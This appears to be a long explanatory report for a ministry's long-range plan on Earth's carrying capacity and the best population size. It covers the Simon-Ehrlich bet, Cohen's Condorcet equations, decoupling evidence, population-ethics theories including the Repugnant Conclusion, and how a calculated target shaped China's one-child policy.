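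Michael Kremer tested the theory in 1993 on regions that rising seas cut off from one another after the last ice age. By 1500 the largest region, Eurasia with Africa, had the most advanced technology and the densest population. The Americas, Australia and Tasmania followed in order of size, as the theory predicts. However, four regions are a small sample, and Eurasia also had more plants and animals that people could domesticate.

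Ideas may also be getting harder to find. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated in 2020 that doubling the number of components on a computer chip took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. If the same is true in other fields, progress depends on a growing number of researchers, and a shrinking population would eventually slow that progress.

### The 1980 bet

The economist Julian Simon made the case most confidently in *The Ultimate Resource* (1981). He accepted that population growth could make a material scarce for a while and raise its price. But he argued that the higher price would lead people to use less, look for new deposits, find substitutes and recycle, and that the material would eventually cost less than before.

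Simon offered to bet on it, and Paul Ehrlich, the biologist behind several of the low population estimates, accepted. According to HumanProgress' *Luck or insight*, Ehrlich and two colleagues chose $1,000 worth of copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten in October 1980. Simon would pay the difference if the basket cost more after inflation ten years later, and Ehrlich would pay if it cost less. The world's population grew by about 800 million in that decade, but all five metals became cheaper, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07. Under those terms, the cheque implies that the basket's price fell by about 58%. HumanProgress, a website sympathetic to Simon, puts the fall at 36%, perhaps because it used different price data.

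Simon was lucky in the decade the bet covered. *Luck or Skill?* (Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski, 2009) repeated the bet for every ten-year period between 1900 and 2007. The winner depends on how long the bet runs and how one measures the price.

| Version of the bet | Who wins more often |
|---|---|
| Ten-year periods, 1900–2007, prices adjusted for inflation | Ehrlich, 61% |
| Twenty-five-year periods, same prices | Ehrlich, 59% |
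| Ten-year periods to 2019, prices in hours of work | Simon, 54% |
| The same, leaving out years when the US was at war | Simon, 70% |

The first two rows come from Kiel and colleagues and the last two from HumanProgress. All the percentages are less reliable than they look because the periods overlap. The bet starting in 1950 shares nine of its ten years with the one starting in 1951, so a century provides only about ten separate tests.

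The third row also depends on wages. Measured in hours of work, the five metals became 87% cheaper for American blue-collar workers between 1900 and 2019, but their dollar price rose about thirtyfold. They took fewer hours to buy because wages rose more than two-hundredfold. This is good evidence that workers became richer while the population grew, and weaker evidence that metals became easier to get. Kirchner, in *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years*, leaves out tungsten and finds that, adjusted for inflation alone, copper and chromium cost more in 2024 than in 1980, while nickel and tin cost less.

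Metals are also a favourable case for Simon because his four responses start with a price rise, and metals have owners who charge for them. Nobody pays for fish in the open ocean or for space in the atmosphere, so these can run down without a price rise to give people a reason to save them. Ehrlich and Simon never agreed on a second bet. In 1995 Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered to bet on trends such as temperature and farm soil per person, but Simon declined because he wanted direct measures of human welfare.

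### Cohen's equations

Cohen put Malthus and Condorcet into one pair of equations in 1995:

dP/dt = rP(K − P)

dK/dt = c × dP/dt

Here P is the population and K is the number of people Earth can support at that moment. The first equation is a version of the logistic equation, and K − P is the room left for growth. In the second, each additional person raises the limit K by c people. How the population grows therefore depends on c, which Cohen named the Condorcet parameter.

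Suppose, purely for illustration, that 8.3 billion people live on a planet that can support 10 billion, which leaves room for 1.7 billion more. If c is 0.5, those 1.7 billion create room for another 0.85 billion, who create room for 0.425 billion, and so on. The additions shrink and sum to 3.4 billion:

final population = P + (K − P) ÷ (1 − c)

| c | What happens |
|---|---|
| −0.5 | Levels off at 9.4 billion, because each extra person damages the limit |
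| 0 | Levels off at 10 billion |
| 0.5 | Levels off at 11.7 billion |
| 0.9 | Levels off at 25.3 billion |
| 1 | Grows exponentially for ever, since the room left never changes |
| 1.5 | Grows faster and faster, and becomes infinite after about 73 years if growth starts at 0.85% a year |

Teaching notes from Grinnell College suggest that a c between 0 and 1 is the most realistic for humans, and that a value above 1 would require people to become more productive the more of them work together. This range still leaves the final population very uncertain. In the table, raising c from 0.5 to 0.9 more than doubles the final population, and nobody can measure c because nobody can observe K.

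A constant c also fails to match history, in which growth sped up for centuries and then slowed. Cohen therefore made c depend on the population:

c = L ÷ P

L is a fixed number of people. When the population is smaller than L, c is above 1 and each newcomer adds more room than they take up, so growth accelerates. Once the population passes L, each newcomer adds less than they take up, and growth slows. The reasoning is that an extra person contributes less when more people share the same resources.

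In *Population growth and the earth's human carrying capacity*, Miller gives Cohen's value for L as 3.7 billion, about the number of people alive in 1970, when growth had recently peaked. With that value, c was nearly 15 in the year 1 and is about 0.45 now. Solving the equations with the other values in Miller's worksheet gives a population that levels off at about 15.5 billion.

The curve's values imply that growth peaked at about 1% a year, when the real peak was about 2.1%, although the curve looks close to estimates of past population on a chart of two thousand years. L also comes from fitting the curve to the historical slowdown, so the curve didn't predict that slowdown.

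### Many futures from one past

Cohen stressed that past growth is compatible with many futures, including collapse, and later work with population records supports this. He did not offer the curve as a forecast.

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a curve to population estimates going back to the year 400 and found that it reached infinity in late 2026. In *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene*, Drozd-Rzoska, Sojecka and Rzoska (2025) show that this curve matches Cohen's equations with c above 1, and argue that it is still the best description of growth for most of the industrial era. In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko (2025) also finds this kind of growth between 1700 and 2000, then adds a term that makes the curve peak instead of reaching infinity.

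| Curve | What it implies comes next |
|---|---|
| Von Foerster and colleagues | Infinite population in November 2026 |
| Cohen's equations with L at 3.7 billion | A rise towards 15.5 billion |
| Bradshaw and colleagues' line from 1962 | A rise towards 12 billion |
| Yakovenko | A peak of 8.23 billion in 2030, then a fall to under 6 billion by 2062 |

The first curve had to fail eventually, because no population can become infinite, and growth has been slowing since the 1960s. Yakovenko's peak looks too low, since the UN already counts about 8.3 billion people, although its figures are slightly higher than the World Bank data he used. All four curves match long stretches of the past.

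Collapse is possible even in Cohen's simplest equations. If c is above 1 and the population is slightly larger than K, the population shrinks as more people die or people have fewer children, and K falls faster than the population does. The gap widens and both shrink towards zero. A society that needs many specialists to keep its farms and power stations running might behave a little like this after a disaster.

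The version with L leaves out another route to collapse, the exhaustion of aquifers and soils that is central to the argument about overshoot. Stutz (2014), in *Modeling the Pre-Industrial Roots of Modern Super-Exponential Population Growth*, points out that as population in this version approaches its final level, K grows more slowly but never falls. Stutz has consumption reduce K by an amount that rises faster than population does, so that beyond some size each extra person lowers K. This is more realistic, but it adds two more quantities that nobody has measured.

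### The argument that too few people is the greater risk

If people raise the limit by having ideas, a shrinking population has a drawback that food and energy calculations leave out. The economists Dean Spears and Michael Geruso make this case in their book *After the Spike* (2025). Morris's review of the book, also titled *After the Spike*, quotes its three main claims: people everywhere will most likely choose to have too few children to replace themselves, a stable population would be better than a shrinking one, and nobody yet knows how to stabilise the population.

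Small differences in family size have very large effects on population over centuries. At 1.5 births per woman, against a replacement level of about 2.1, each generation is about 71% as large as the one before. A population of ten billion would fall to about 350 million after ten generations, or roughly 300 years.

According to a summary from their publisher, Penguin, Spears and Geruso expect progress in living standards to slow or even reverse as this happens. They also deny that fewer people would solve the climate crisis, and the timing supports them. The UN's central projection has the population growing until the mid-2080s, while governments hoping to limit warming need emissions to fall decades earlier. The point is weaker for land, rivers and wildlife, where damage continues for as long as people farm. In a plan that runs to 2176, a population decline that starts in 2085 could reduce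 that damage for about ninety years.

In *If something can't go on forever, it will stop* (2025), the economist John Quiggin disputes the long decline itself. He applies the rule in his title to fertility, and sees no good reason to panic about low birth rates. He mentions the science-fiction writer Charlie Stross's guess that civilisation needs about 100 million people. At 1.5 births per woman, the population would take about 400 years to fall that far from 10 billion, and many things could change in the meantime. But a decline that stopped at 500 million would fit the rule as well as one that stopped at 5 billion, and Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick found no economic force that would push fertility back up.

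Other critics accept more of the forecast but object to how people may use it. In *Defusing the Depopulation Bomb*, Karpf calls Spears and Geruso's book in effect a liberal case for pronatalism, the policy of encouraging births, and warns that calls for more babies tend to turn into calls for more of the right kind of babies. The reviewer Paul Morland agrees with Spears and Geruso that governments must not roll back women's education or reproductive rights, but thinks they would persuade more people to act by emphasizing an economy that becomes unsustainable within a few decades rather than a world that empties over centuries.

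The ministry may be right to worry about both, because a country can have too few workers to maintain its dams and too little water for its farms.

### Whether income can grow while damage falls

For the optimists to be right, inventions must reduce the harm people do to nature by enough to outweigh the growth in what people buy. Economists distinguish relative decoupling, in which damage grows more slowly than income, from absolute decoupling, in which damage falls while income grows. Where people already take too much from nature, only absolute decoupling reduces the excess.

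Helmut Haberl and colleagues reviewed 835 studies in 2020. They found that relative decoupling is common for materials and carbon dioxide. Lasting absolute decoupling is rare, and most examples are recent cuts in rich countries' carbon dioxide emissions.

Trade explains part of those cuts. If a country closes its steelworks and imports the same steel, its own emissions fall but the world's do not. Researchers correct for this by counting emissions where people use the goods. Jefim Vogel and Jason Hickel reported in 2023 that, by this measure, 11 of 36 high-income countries cut their carbon dioxide emissions between 2013 and 2019 while their economies grew, so imports do not account for all of the progress. But at the rates those 11 countries achieved, cutting emissions by 95% would take more than 220 years on average.

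The evidence on materials is worse for the optimists. In 2015, Thomas Wiedmann and colleagues traced the raw materials behind each country's imports and found that 10% more income went with about 6% more material use. Several rich countries that seemed to be using less material had moved the mining and quarrying abroad. World extraction of materials has more than tripled since 1970, while the population has slightly more than doubled.

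Land is an intermediate case. In the EAT-Lancet Commission's models, farmland grows much more slowly than the population on present trends because yields keep rising. But much of the past gain in yields came from fertiliser and irrigation, and in the same models nitrogen and phosphorus use grows far faster than farmland. Farmers have reduced pressure on forests partly by increasing pressure on rivers.

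Progress on carbon matters most for the footprint-based population estimates. It does much less for the nitrogen limit in Gerten and colleagues' food study.

### What efficiency can hide

Rees, who helped to develop the ecological footprint, thinks the whole record of rising limits is misleading. He argues in *Overshoot* (2023) that cheap fossil energy gave people access to all the other resources they needed to grow in number, but only temporarily relieved the shortages that had held earlier populations down. Fossil fuels still supplied about 82% of the world's primary energy in 2021. On this view, Simon and Boserup mistook the rapid use of a finite stock for a permanent rise in the limit, and the population will fall sharply unless people deliberately reduce it to about 2 billion.

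Better technology can hide the loss of a resource. Suppose an aquifer under the ministry's country holds 500 cubic kilometres of water. Rain adds 5 a year and farmers pump 10, so it will be empty in 100 years. If new crop varieties double the food grown with each litre and farmers keep pumping 10, harvests double and food gets cheaper. But the aquifer still runs dry in 2126, fifty years before the plan ends, and the water supply then halves. If farmers instead use the new varieties to grow the same amount of food with half the water, the aquifer lasts indefinitely.

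Efficiency is therefore compatible with either outcome, so an AI planner would need to know the depth of the water table, as well as yields and prices, to tell which one is occurring.

Rees is less persuasive on whether anything can replace fossil fuels. Rees calculates that replacing 45% of fossil fuels with electricity by 2030 would mean building 1.2 times the world's stock of wind and solar equipment every year for seven years, and calls this impossible. Over fifty years, the same task would mean building about a sixth of that stock each year, before allowing for worn-out equipment and growing demand. The world already builds more than that. Clean electricity would remove the largest part of the overshoot Rees measures, but it would not refill the aquifer.

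## How ethical theories change the best population size

Suppose researchers settled every dispute about soil, water, energy and invention, and agreed that Earth could support either 3.1 billion people on $20,000 each or 12.5 billion people on $10,000 each, for as far ahead as anyone plans. (Both pairs of figures come from Dasgupta's model of the world economy.) Planners would still not know which of the two worlds is better.

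Daily and colleagues wrote in their 1994 essay that the best population size must lie between the smallest population that could survive, perhaps 500 people, and the largest the planet can sustain. Between those bounds, the choice "becomes a matter of social preference". Philosophers have looked for a more specific answer. Economists originally looked for the population with the best economic output, as Arrhenius and Campbell explain in *The Problem of Optimal Population Size*, but most people who study the question now focus on well-being.

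### Four views of what makes a population better

The main theories start from a number for how well each person's life goes. A life at the zero level, where this number is zero, is neither good nor bad for the person living it. Suppose that, in the two worlds described earlier, people with an income of $5,000 are at the zero level and each doubling of income adds one unit of well-being. People on $10,000 then have 1 unit each, and people on $20,000 have 2.

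| View | What makes a population better | Better of the two worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Total view | More well-being, added up over everyone | 12.5 billion people |
| Average view | More well-being per person | 3.1 billion |
| Critical-level view | More well-being in total, counting only the amount by which each life exceeds a critical level above zero (lives below it count against) | 3.1 billion, if the critical level corresponds to $9,000 |
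| Person-affecting views | Being better for particular people | Neither, if the two worlds contain different people |

On the total view, the larger world is better because it contains 12.5 billion units of wellbeing, compared with 6.2 billion in the smaller one. That ranking depends on the zero level, the income at which life is neither good nor bad. If the zero level is above about $7,900, the smaller world has the higher total.

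The theories also disagree about what to count. Ord (2014) complains in *Overpopulation or Underpopulation?* that people often discuss the costs of population growth but ignore its benefits, including the value of the extra lives themselves. This omission is serious on the total view, whereas on the average view an extra life matters only through its effect on average wellbeing.

### The Repugnant Conclusion

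The philosopher Derek Parfit described the best-known problem for the total view in 1984. The view implies that some much larger population would be better than ten billion people with excellent lives, even if everyone in the larger population had a life "barely worth living". Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion and took it as a reason to reject the total view.

Rejecting the total view isn't enough to escape it, however. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* sets out an argument that reaches the same place by steps most people find reasonable. With invented numbers, it runs as follows:

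1. Ten billion people have a well-being of 100 each.
2. Another ten billion people come into existence at 50 each, and nobody else is affected. Adding good lives at no cost to anyone doesn't seem to make the world worse.
3. Everyone moves to 80. The average rises from 75 to 80 and the inequality disappears, so this seems better than step 2.

Twenty billion people with a well-being of 80 therefore seem better than ten billion at 100. Repeating the argument twenty times gives about 10 quadrillion people with a well-being just above 1.

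Parfit (2016), still looking for a way to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, suggested that enough people with a high quality of life could be better than any number of people whose lives were much less good. This avoids the conclusion, but it raises another problem. In a series of populations, each with twice as many people as the last and lives a fifth less good, the next population must at some point stop being an improvement, and it is hard to say where.

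### Problems for the other views

The average view has consequences that many philosophers find worse. Suppose a billion people have a well-being of 100. Adding another billion at 50 lowers the average to 75, while adding ten million people who suffer, at −10 each, lowers it only to about 99. On the average view, adding the ten million miserable people is therefore better than adding the billion with good lives. If everyone's life is already terrible, adding people whose lives are slightly less terrible counts as an improvement.

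Critical-level views have a similar problem. If the critical level is 20, creating four million people with welfare of 10 each counts as a loss of 40 million, while creating one million people at −10 counts as a loss of 30 million, so creating the million who suffer counts as the better choice. In *Commentary on Partha Dasgupta's Birth and Death*, the economist Eric Maskin offers a limited defence of the view. He argues that parents want their children's lives to be really good, not merely better than nothing, so they might reasonably decline to have a child whose life would fall below some critical level.

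Person-affecting views avoid these sums because they give no weight to creating happy people for its own sake. But they have trouble with large decisions, which change who is born. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes a woman who can either conceive now and have a child whose life will be hard but still worth living, or wait and have a different child with a better life. Most people think she should wait, even though the first child would have no complaint if she didn't, since that child would otherwise never have existed.

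The ministry faces the same problem on a much larger scale. Draining the aquifer would change where people work, whom they meet and when they have children, so different people would be alive in 2150 than if the ministry had protected it. If those people's lives were worth living, then on a strict person-affecting view the ministry would not have harmed them.

Other theories combine these approaches, but Arrhenius has proved that no theory can meet all the conditions on certain lists, even though each condition seems obvious. One such condition is that a population is better if everyone in it is better off. Arrhenius and Campbell see three responses: give up a condition, become sceptical about morality, or explain why the proofs matter less than they seem to. The philosopher Hilary Greaves concludes in *Population axiology* (2017) that choosing a theory appears to mean choosing which intuition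 to give up.

### The 2021 statement

In *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh et al., 2021), 29 researchers, most of them philosophers and economists, agreed that an ethical theory can be adequate even if it implies the Repugnant Conclusion. They argued that their field had spent too long trying to avoid the conclusion, but they did not endorse it, the total view or any population policy.

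They agreed for different reasons. Some think the intuition against the conclusion is unreliable because people can't picture such large numbers and may imagine a life barely worth living as a bad one. *In Defence of Repugnance* (Huemer 2008) accepts the conclusion outright. Other signatories doubt that "a life worth living" is clear enough for anyone to judge the claim.

Some philosophers point out that the average view has repugnant results of its own. Suppose 100 billion people have already lived at a welfare level of zero. Adding 1 billion people at level 100 raises the average to 0.99, but adding 200 billion people at level 2 raises it to 1.33. On the average view, the vast number of barely good lives is therefore the better addition.

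When Dean Spears, a signatory, announced the statement online, several readers objected that it relied on the authority of its signatories. One asked how anyone could know that 30 equally prominent researchers wouldn't sign the opposite. Spears (2021) replied that the statement takes a substantive position. Twenty-nine chosen signatories are not a survey, but their claim is modest. Parfit came close to it late in life, when he called it a "mistake" to have rejected strong arguments just because their conclusions seemed implausible.

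### An illustration: the best population in Dasgupta's model

Applying the total and average views to the same economy shows how much the choice of theory matters. The calculation here is an illustration and not an estimate. With rounded inputs, Dasgupta's model gives:

income per person = $1.116 billion ÷ √N

N is the population, and each person's well-being is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their income to the zero-level income. This is the same measure as before, in different units.

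Adding 1% more people lowers everyone's income by about 0.5%, which reduces each person's well-being by about 0.005. On the total view, the population is the best size when the well-being of the added people equals the total loss to everyone else. This happens when each person's well-being is 0.5, which corresponds to an income 1.65 times the zero level.

| Income at the zero level | Best income | Best population |
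|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $1,650 | 458 billion |
| $5,000 | $8,240 | 18 billion |
| $10,000 | $16,500 | 4.6 billion |

The land, machines and technology are the same in every row. A tenfold disagreement about the zero level changes the best population a hundredfold. The shape of the well-being curve matters much less. If well-being rose in direct proportion to income above the zero level, the best income would be twice the zero level, and each population would be about a third smaller.

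There is no agreed way to find the zero level. The total view would favor the 3.1 billion people that the model allows at $20,000 each only if the zero level were about $12,100. A zero level that high would mean that life is bad for the billions of people who now live on less, and most of them would surely disagree. A low zero level has the opposite problem, because the total view then favors an enormous and very poor population.

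A critical-level view gives the same table, with the critical income replacing the zero-level income. Someone who thinks life becomes good at $1,000, but that a new life improves the world only above $10,000, would therefore also choose 4.6 billion.

In this model, the average view always favours fewer people, down to a single person with an income of more than $1 billion. The model leaves out the benefits of scale, such as specialised work, shared inventions and staffed hospitals. Maskin shows that including these benefits gives the average view a definite best population, though one considerably smaller than the total view's. The average view would favour shrinking the population until the benefits lost by halving it again outweighed the 41% gain in income. In *Climate change and optimum population* (2017), Greaves says it isn't clear, even approximately, what population size would give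 the highest average well-being.

Dasgupta fitted the model to the economy of 2019, so it can't be trusted far from today's numbers. Its 458 billion people would produce over six times the world output of 2019, and Franck and colleagues thought even the most productive farming could feed only 282 billion.

### Dasgupta's own ethical approach

Dasgupta rejects both the total and the average view, and in *Birth and Death* he argues for what he calls Generation-Relative Utilitarianism. It resembles the way a couple might decide whether to have another child. They give the possible child's well-being some weight, but less than their own or that of their existing children. If the child is born, it shares the family's resources equally.

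To include this weight in the illustration, suppose 8.3 billion people are alive, the zero level is $5,000, and any newcomers live alongside them on the same income.

| Weight on possible people | Best population |
|---|---|
| Full weight, as on the total view | 18 billion |
| Three-quarters | About 15 billion |
| Half | 8.3 billion, with nobody added |

Dasgupta's fuller model covers many generations and includes the limits of the biosphere. Cafaro reports that the model puts the best population size between 0.5 and 5 billion, depending partly on the weight given to future people.

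Critics call the approach incoherent because the ranking of two worlds depends on who is judging. In the half-weight case, today's 8.3 billion people would prefer that nobody be added. But if 18 billion people were alive, they would all count fully and would judge their own world to be better. Dasgupta accepts this and argues that people always choose from within some state of the world. That is a fair description of how parents choose. But the weight has no obvious value, and in the illustration, reducing it from three-quarters to a half lowers the best population size by about 7 billion.

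Maskin agrees with Dasgupta that the present generation shouldn't try to set the size of any generation after the next, because that is for future people to decide. A plan that runs to 2176 covers about five generations. On this view, the ministry may plan for the populations that later generations might choose, but it should not set a target for them.

### People alive at once and people over all time

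The best population size can mean the best number of people alive at one time or the best number who ever live. Either can change without the other. If people live for 80 years, a population of 8 billion lasting 8,000 years and a population of 4 billion lasting 16,000 years both amount to 800 billion lives. Greaves calls a change from the first pattern to the second "population spreading".

On the total view, whether a larger or smaller population is better depends on what ends human history. If an asteroid will end it on a fixed date, a larger population at any one time means more lives overall. If crowding makes war or ecological collapse more likely, a smaller population could last longer and include more people overall. In *Extinction risk and population ethics* (2016), Greaves finds that this gives supporters of the total view some reason to favour a smaller population now.

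Average well-being can be calculated over the people alive at one time or over everyone who ever lives. Calculations of the best living standard usually use the first average. Greaves shows that judging the world by this average each year has an unacceptable result, because the early deaths of everyone with below-average well-being would count as an improvement, even if all their lives were excellent. If the average covers everyone who ever lives, whether a new child raises or lowers it depends on how well people lived in ancient Egypt.

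The distinction also affects the environmental argument for fewer people. Peak warming depends almost entirely on the total carbon dioxide people emit, so how quickly they emit it hardly matters. If half as many people took twice as long to burn the same fuel, the peak would be about the same. The finding that 1% more people goes with nearly 1% more emissions applies to a given period, so it doesn't establish whether a smaller population would emit less in total.

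Greaves still thinks a smaller population would probably help. The output of solar panels doesn't depend on how many people are alive, so each person would get more clean energy. Slower warming would also give wildlife more time to move. Trees can shift their range by about 1 kilometre a decade and rodents by about 12, while the climates they need could move by 10 to 20 kilometres a decade or more. Greaves calls the overall effect on emissions a guess, because fewer people would also mean fewer researchers working on clean energy.

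### The weight of other species

The theories above usually count only human well-being. In Dasgupta's model, a forest matters because people use it. He told Cafaro that he had made minimal assumptions to show that people would need to limit their numbers even if they cared only about themselves. But at the end of *Birth and Death*, Dasgupta writes that usefulness alone isn't enough to justify protecting species.

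Cafaro shows that reserving half the Earth for other species would lower Dasgupta's range from 0.5 to 5 billion people to between 0.25 and 2.5 billion. The populations in the illustration would also halve, while the best incomes would stay the same. Reserving a tenth would lower the populations by only a tenth. Biologists can estimate how many species each choice would save, but not how many human lives it is worth forgoing to save them.

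A planner that sets land aside is trying to protect species. It could instead count the well-being of individual animals, which can lead to different advice. An extra person who eats eggs adds hens to the world, and if those hens have bad lives, the person's arrival could lower total well-being. The planner would then need a zero level for hens, a way to compare hens with people, and a view on whether the wild animals that lose their homes to the grain field have good or bad lives.

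### Choosing without knowing which theory is right

Some philosophers have looked for a rule for acting sensibly when people are unsure which moral theory is true. *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* compares three proposed rules. Choice-worthiness is how strongly a theory supports an option.

Suppose an adviser gives the total view a 40% chance of being right, the average view 35% and the critical-level view 25%. The adviser then applies each proposal to the two worlds from the start of this section.

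| Proposal | How it works | Better world |
|---|---|---|
| My Favorite Theory | Follow the likeliest theory | 12.5 billion people |
| My Favorite Option | Choose the option most likely to be right | 3.1 billion |
| Maximise expected choice-worthiness | Weigh each theory by its probability and by how much it says is at stake | Depends on how the theories are compared |

The recommendation from My Favorite Theory can change for trivial reasons. If the adviser splits the total view into two versions with different zero levels and gives each a 20% probability, the average view becomes the most likely theory and the recommendation switches to the smaller world. My Favorite Option doesn't account for the stakes, so it can favor an option that is slightly better on two theories but catastrophic on a third.

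*Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* defends the remaining proposal, which avoids both faults. People handle ordinary risk in a similar way when they insure a house against a fire that will probably never happen. But the proposal needs a common scale for theories that measure different things. On the total view, the larger world is better by about 6 billion units. On the average view, the smaller world is better by 1 unit per person. If the adviser compares those numbers directly, the total view outweighs the average view unless the total view's chance of being right is below about one in 6 billion. If the adviser instead scales the gap between the two worlds to be the same size under each theory, the smaller world is favored by 60% to 40%.

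Observation doesn't determine which scale is right or what the 40%, 35% and 25% should be. If the ministry doesn't choose the scale and the percentages, an AI planner that uses this method has to choose them for the ministry.

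## How a calculated population target shaped China's one-child policy

In 1980 China's leaders received the kind of answer the ministry is asking for, a single figure for the best population and a plan for reaching it. A group led by the missile scientist Song Jian estimated that the best population for China in about a hundred years would be 650 to 700 million, roughly two-thirds of the country's population of one billion at the time. The group said couples should have one child each to reach that target. The government adopted that limit the same year and kept some form of it until the end of 2015.

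The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh gives the fullest account of the decision. In *Science, Modernity, and the Making of China's One-Child Policy* (2003), she argues that the policy's core ideas came from Western science, particularly from the Club of Rome, which commissioned *The Limits to Growth*. Other scholars think she overstates the scientists' role.

### Steering a population like a missile

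Song specialised in control theory, the mathematics of steering a system towards a goal. An engineer writes equations for a missile's motion, chooses a target and works backwards to the steering needed to hit it. In 1978 Song went to a control engineering congress in Helsinki and came across European work that treated population the same way. Greenhalgh told Marketplace (2010), an American radio programme, that Song used the same formulas for people and missiles and changed only the inputs.

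In simplified form, two rules move the population forward by a year:

people aged a + 1 next year = people aged a this year × share who survive

births = births per woman × Σ (women aged a × share of lifetime births that occur at age a)

Demographers use much the same rules for ordinary projections. Control theory adds a target and treats births per woman as the variable to adjust to reach it. Song's group recommended lowering fertility to one child per couple by 1985, holding it there for 20 to 40 years, and then raising it slowly to the replacement level of 2.1.

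The group also projected China's population without such a policy. In its highest projection, women kept having three children each and the population reached 4 billion by 2080. The arithmetic is roughly right. Three births per woman is about 1.43 times the replacement level, so a billion people would become about 3.5 billion over three and a half generations, and China's young population would have pushed the total higher. But the assumption that fertility would stay at three for a century was weak. *Challenging Myths About China's One-Child Policy* (Whyte, Wang and Cai, 2015) shows that fertility had fallen from nearly six births per woman in 1970 to 2.7 or 2.8 by the end of the decade.

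By contrast, World3, the model behind *The Limits to Growth*, has no optimum population as a target. Its birth rate responds to income, food and other conditions. Greenhalgh (2005), in *Missile Science, Population Science*, writes that Song modified the Club of Rome's work "boldly and arbitrarily". Whyte and colleagues go further and call the ideas Song borrowed largely discredited. That is harsh on World3, whose projections for the early decades matched the data fairly well, but World3 could not have produced a figure for China because it treats the world as one unit.

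### Where the figures came from

Accounts of the target differ slightly. Whyte and colleagues give it as 700 million or less by about 2080. The Chinese news site Huanqiu reports Song and colleagues' 1981 estimate of under 680 million, based on food and fresh water. Besides engineers, Song's group included the population economist Tian Xueyuan, who co-wrote its March 1980 article in the People's Daily.

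An estimate based on food and water uses a version of Penck's method, which divides supply by need. Huanqiu lists several other estimates for China, which differ widely.

| Estimate | Based on | People |
|---|---|---|
| An earlier optimum | Grain output and jobs | 800 million |
| Song and colleagues, 1981 | Food and fresh water | Under 680 million |
| Cao Mingkui, 1993 | What farmland could produce | 1.72 billion |
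| Zhu Guohong, 1996 | Land | 1.38–1.66 billion |
| Yuan Jianhua and colleagues, 1998 | Fresh water per person | 1.145 billion |

Cao and Zhu estimated how many people the land could carry, so their figures don't contradict a lower optimum. Song and Yuan both estimated a suitable population, and Yuan's figure is at least two-thirds higher than Song's. China's water supply had not grown that much in the seventeen years between the two estimates, so the difference must come mainly from what each team thought a person needs, how much of the supply they thought people could use, or whether food or water set the limit.

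A second number had a more immediate effect. *China's Population Policy in Historical Context* (White, 2016) reports that leading scientists announced in 1979 that China had to stay within 1.2 billion people in 2000 to meet its economic goal of $1,000 of output per person. These figures imply total output of $1.2 trillion. The government later cut the goal to $800 per person. The same output would then have been enough for 1.5 billion people, the number the Party warned in 1980 would keep China poor for another generation. Planners may have cut the goal because they expected less output, in which case the ceiling would have stayed the same. Either way, the 1.2 billion ceiling depended on a chosen income goal and a growth forecast, which a reader could not have known from the ceiling alone.

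China's population went over the ceiling, reaching nearly 1.27 billion in the 2000 census. White reports that the country still exceeded its economic goals for that year.

### Why the engineers prevailed

Social scientists made other proposals. In *Five recommendations for controlling population growth in China*, Liu, Wu and Lin (1980) proposed combining political education with economic measures, such as linking jobs, rations, wages and pensions to family planning. Liang Zhongtang, who became the best-known internal critic of the one-child limit, objected that rural families would find having only one child unthinkable. Farm households needed children's labour, and White explains that a son was the only reliable support in old age because daughters usually joined their husbands' families. Song's equations included none of these factors. They projected the population that would result if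 couples complied, without accounting for what the state would have to do to make them comply.

China could also have adopted a two-child rule with long gaps between births. If women delay their births by an average of five years over a 25-year period, about a fifth fewer births occur in that period, even if each woman eventually has the same number of children. Greenhalgh and the demographer John Bongaarts calculated in 1985 that such a rule could have brought fertility to about the replacement level.

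Song had advantages that had little to do with the quality of the estimate. UC Irvine's *Of Population Projections and Projectiles* (2010) describes him as a protégé of Qian Xuesen, the science adviser Mao trusted. Song's group had computers when few Chinese demographers did, and demography had barely survived the Mao years. Greenhalgh argues that the group presented both the "population crisis" and "the only solution" as numerical facts, which made a political choice look like a scientific finding.

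The scientists' data could not support a range as narrow as 650 to 700 million, which implies that they knew the best population for 2080 to within about 4%. China had not held a census since 1964, and White calls their data "faulty and inadequate". An AI planner could easily produce an equally narrow range, and a ministry's staff might be no better able to check it than Liang was.

### How much the calculation changed

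In *Just One Child* (2008), Greenhalgh argues that a few aerospace engineers in effect hijacked population policy, but the order of events makes that hard to accept in full.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1970s | The state enforces later marriage, longer gaps and fewer births, and fertility halves |
| 1978 | Party leaders begin to consider a one-child limit |
| January–March 1980 | Song's group publishes its projections and target |
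| April 1980 | Song wins over many policymakers at a secret meeting |
| September 1980 | The legislature approves the policy, and the Party defends it in an open letter to members |
| 1984 | The government lets many rural couples have a second child if the first is a girl |

In *Population, Policy, and Politics* (2013), Wang, Cai and Gu conclude that the idea came from Party leaders and that the scientists supplied evidence for it. The demographer Daniel Goodkind compares Song's group to expert witnesses for a government that had already decided. Liang, who took part in the debates of 1980 and had good reason to blame Song, also thinks Greenhalgh overstates the group's role.

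These critics are probably right about where the policy came from. But their objections don't refute the narrower claim that the calculation made the limit stricter and led to its adoption sooner. Zhao Ziyang and Hu Yaobang, two senior leaders, doubted that one child for nearly everyone was feasible, and the projections helped to overcome such doubts. If the narrower claim is right, the calculation mattered most between 1980 and 1984, before the rural exception, a period that included the worst of the coercion.

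### Coercion and its results

In 1983, according to Whyte and colleagues, China carried out 14.4 million abortions, 20.7 million sterilisations and 17.8 million insertions of contraceptive coils. White describes officials forcing women onto trucks and taking them to township headquarters for the operations. Some of the women sterilised that year had finished having children long before and were already using contraception. Families who broke the rules faced fines and job loss, and the state could refuse to register their children, which shut the children out of school and other services.

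Officials had already used many of these methods in the 1970s, before the target was set. But the plan required fertility to reach one child per couple by 1985, so officials had only five years to persuade people.

The campaign also did little at first to lower fertility, which rebounded after 1980 and fluctuated for most of the decade. One reason is that the government focused on limiting the number of children and neglected the rule about late marriage. The average age at first marriage dropped by about two years, and earlier marriages accounted for at least 16% of the rise in fertility in 1981.

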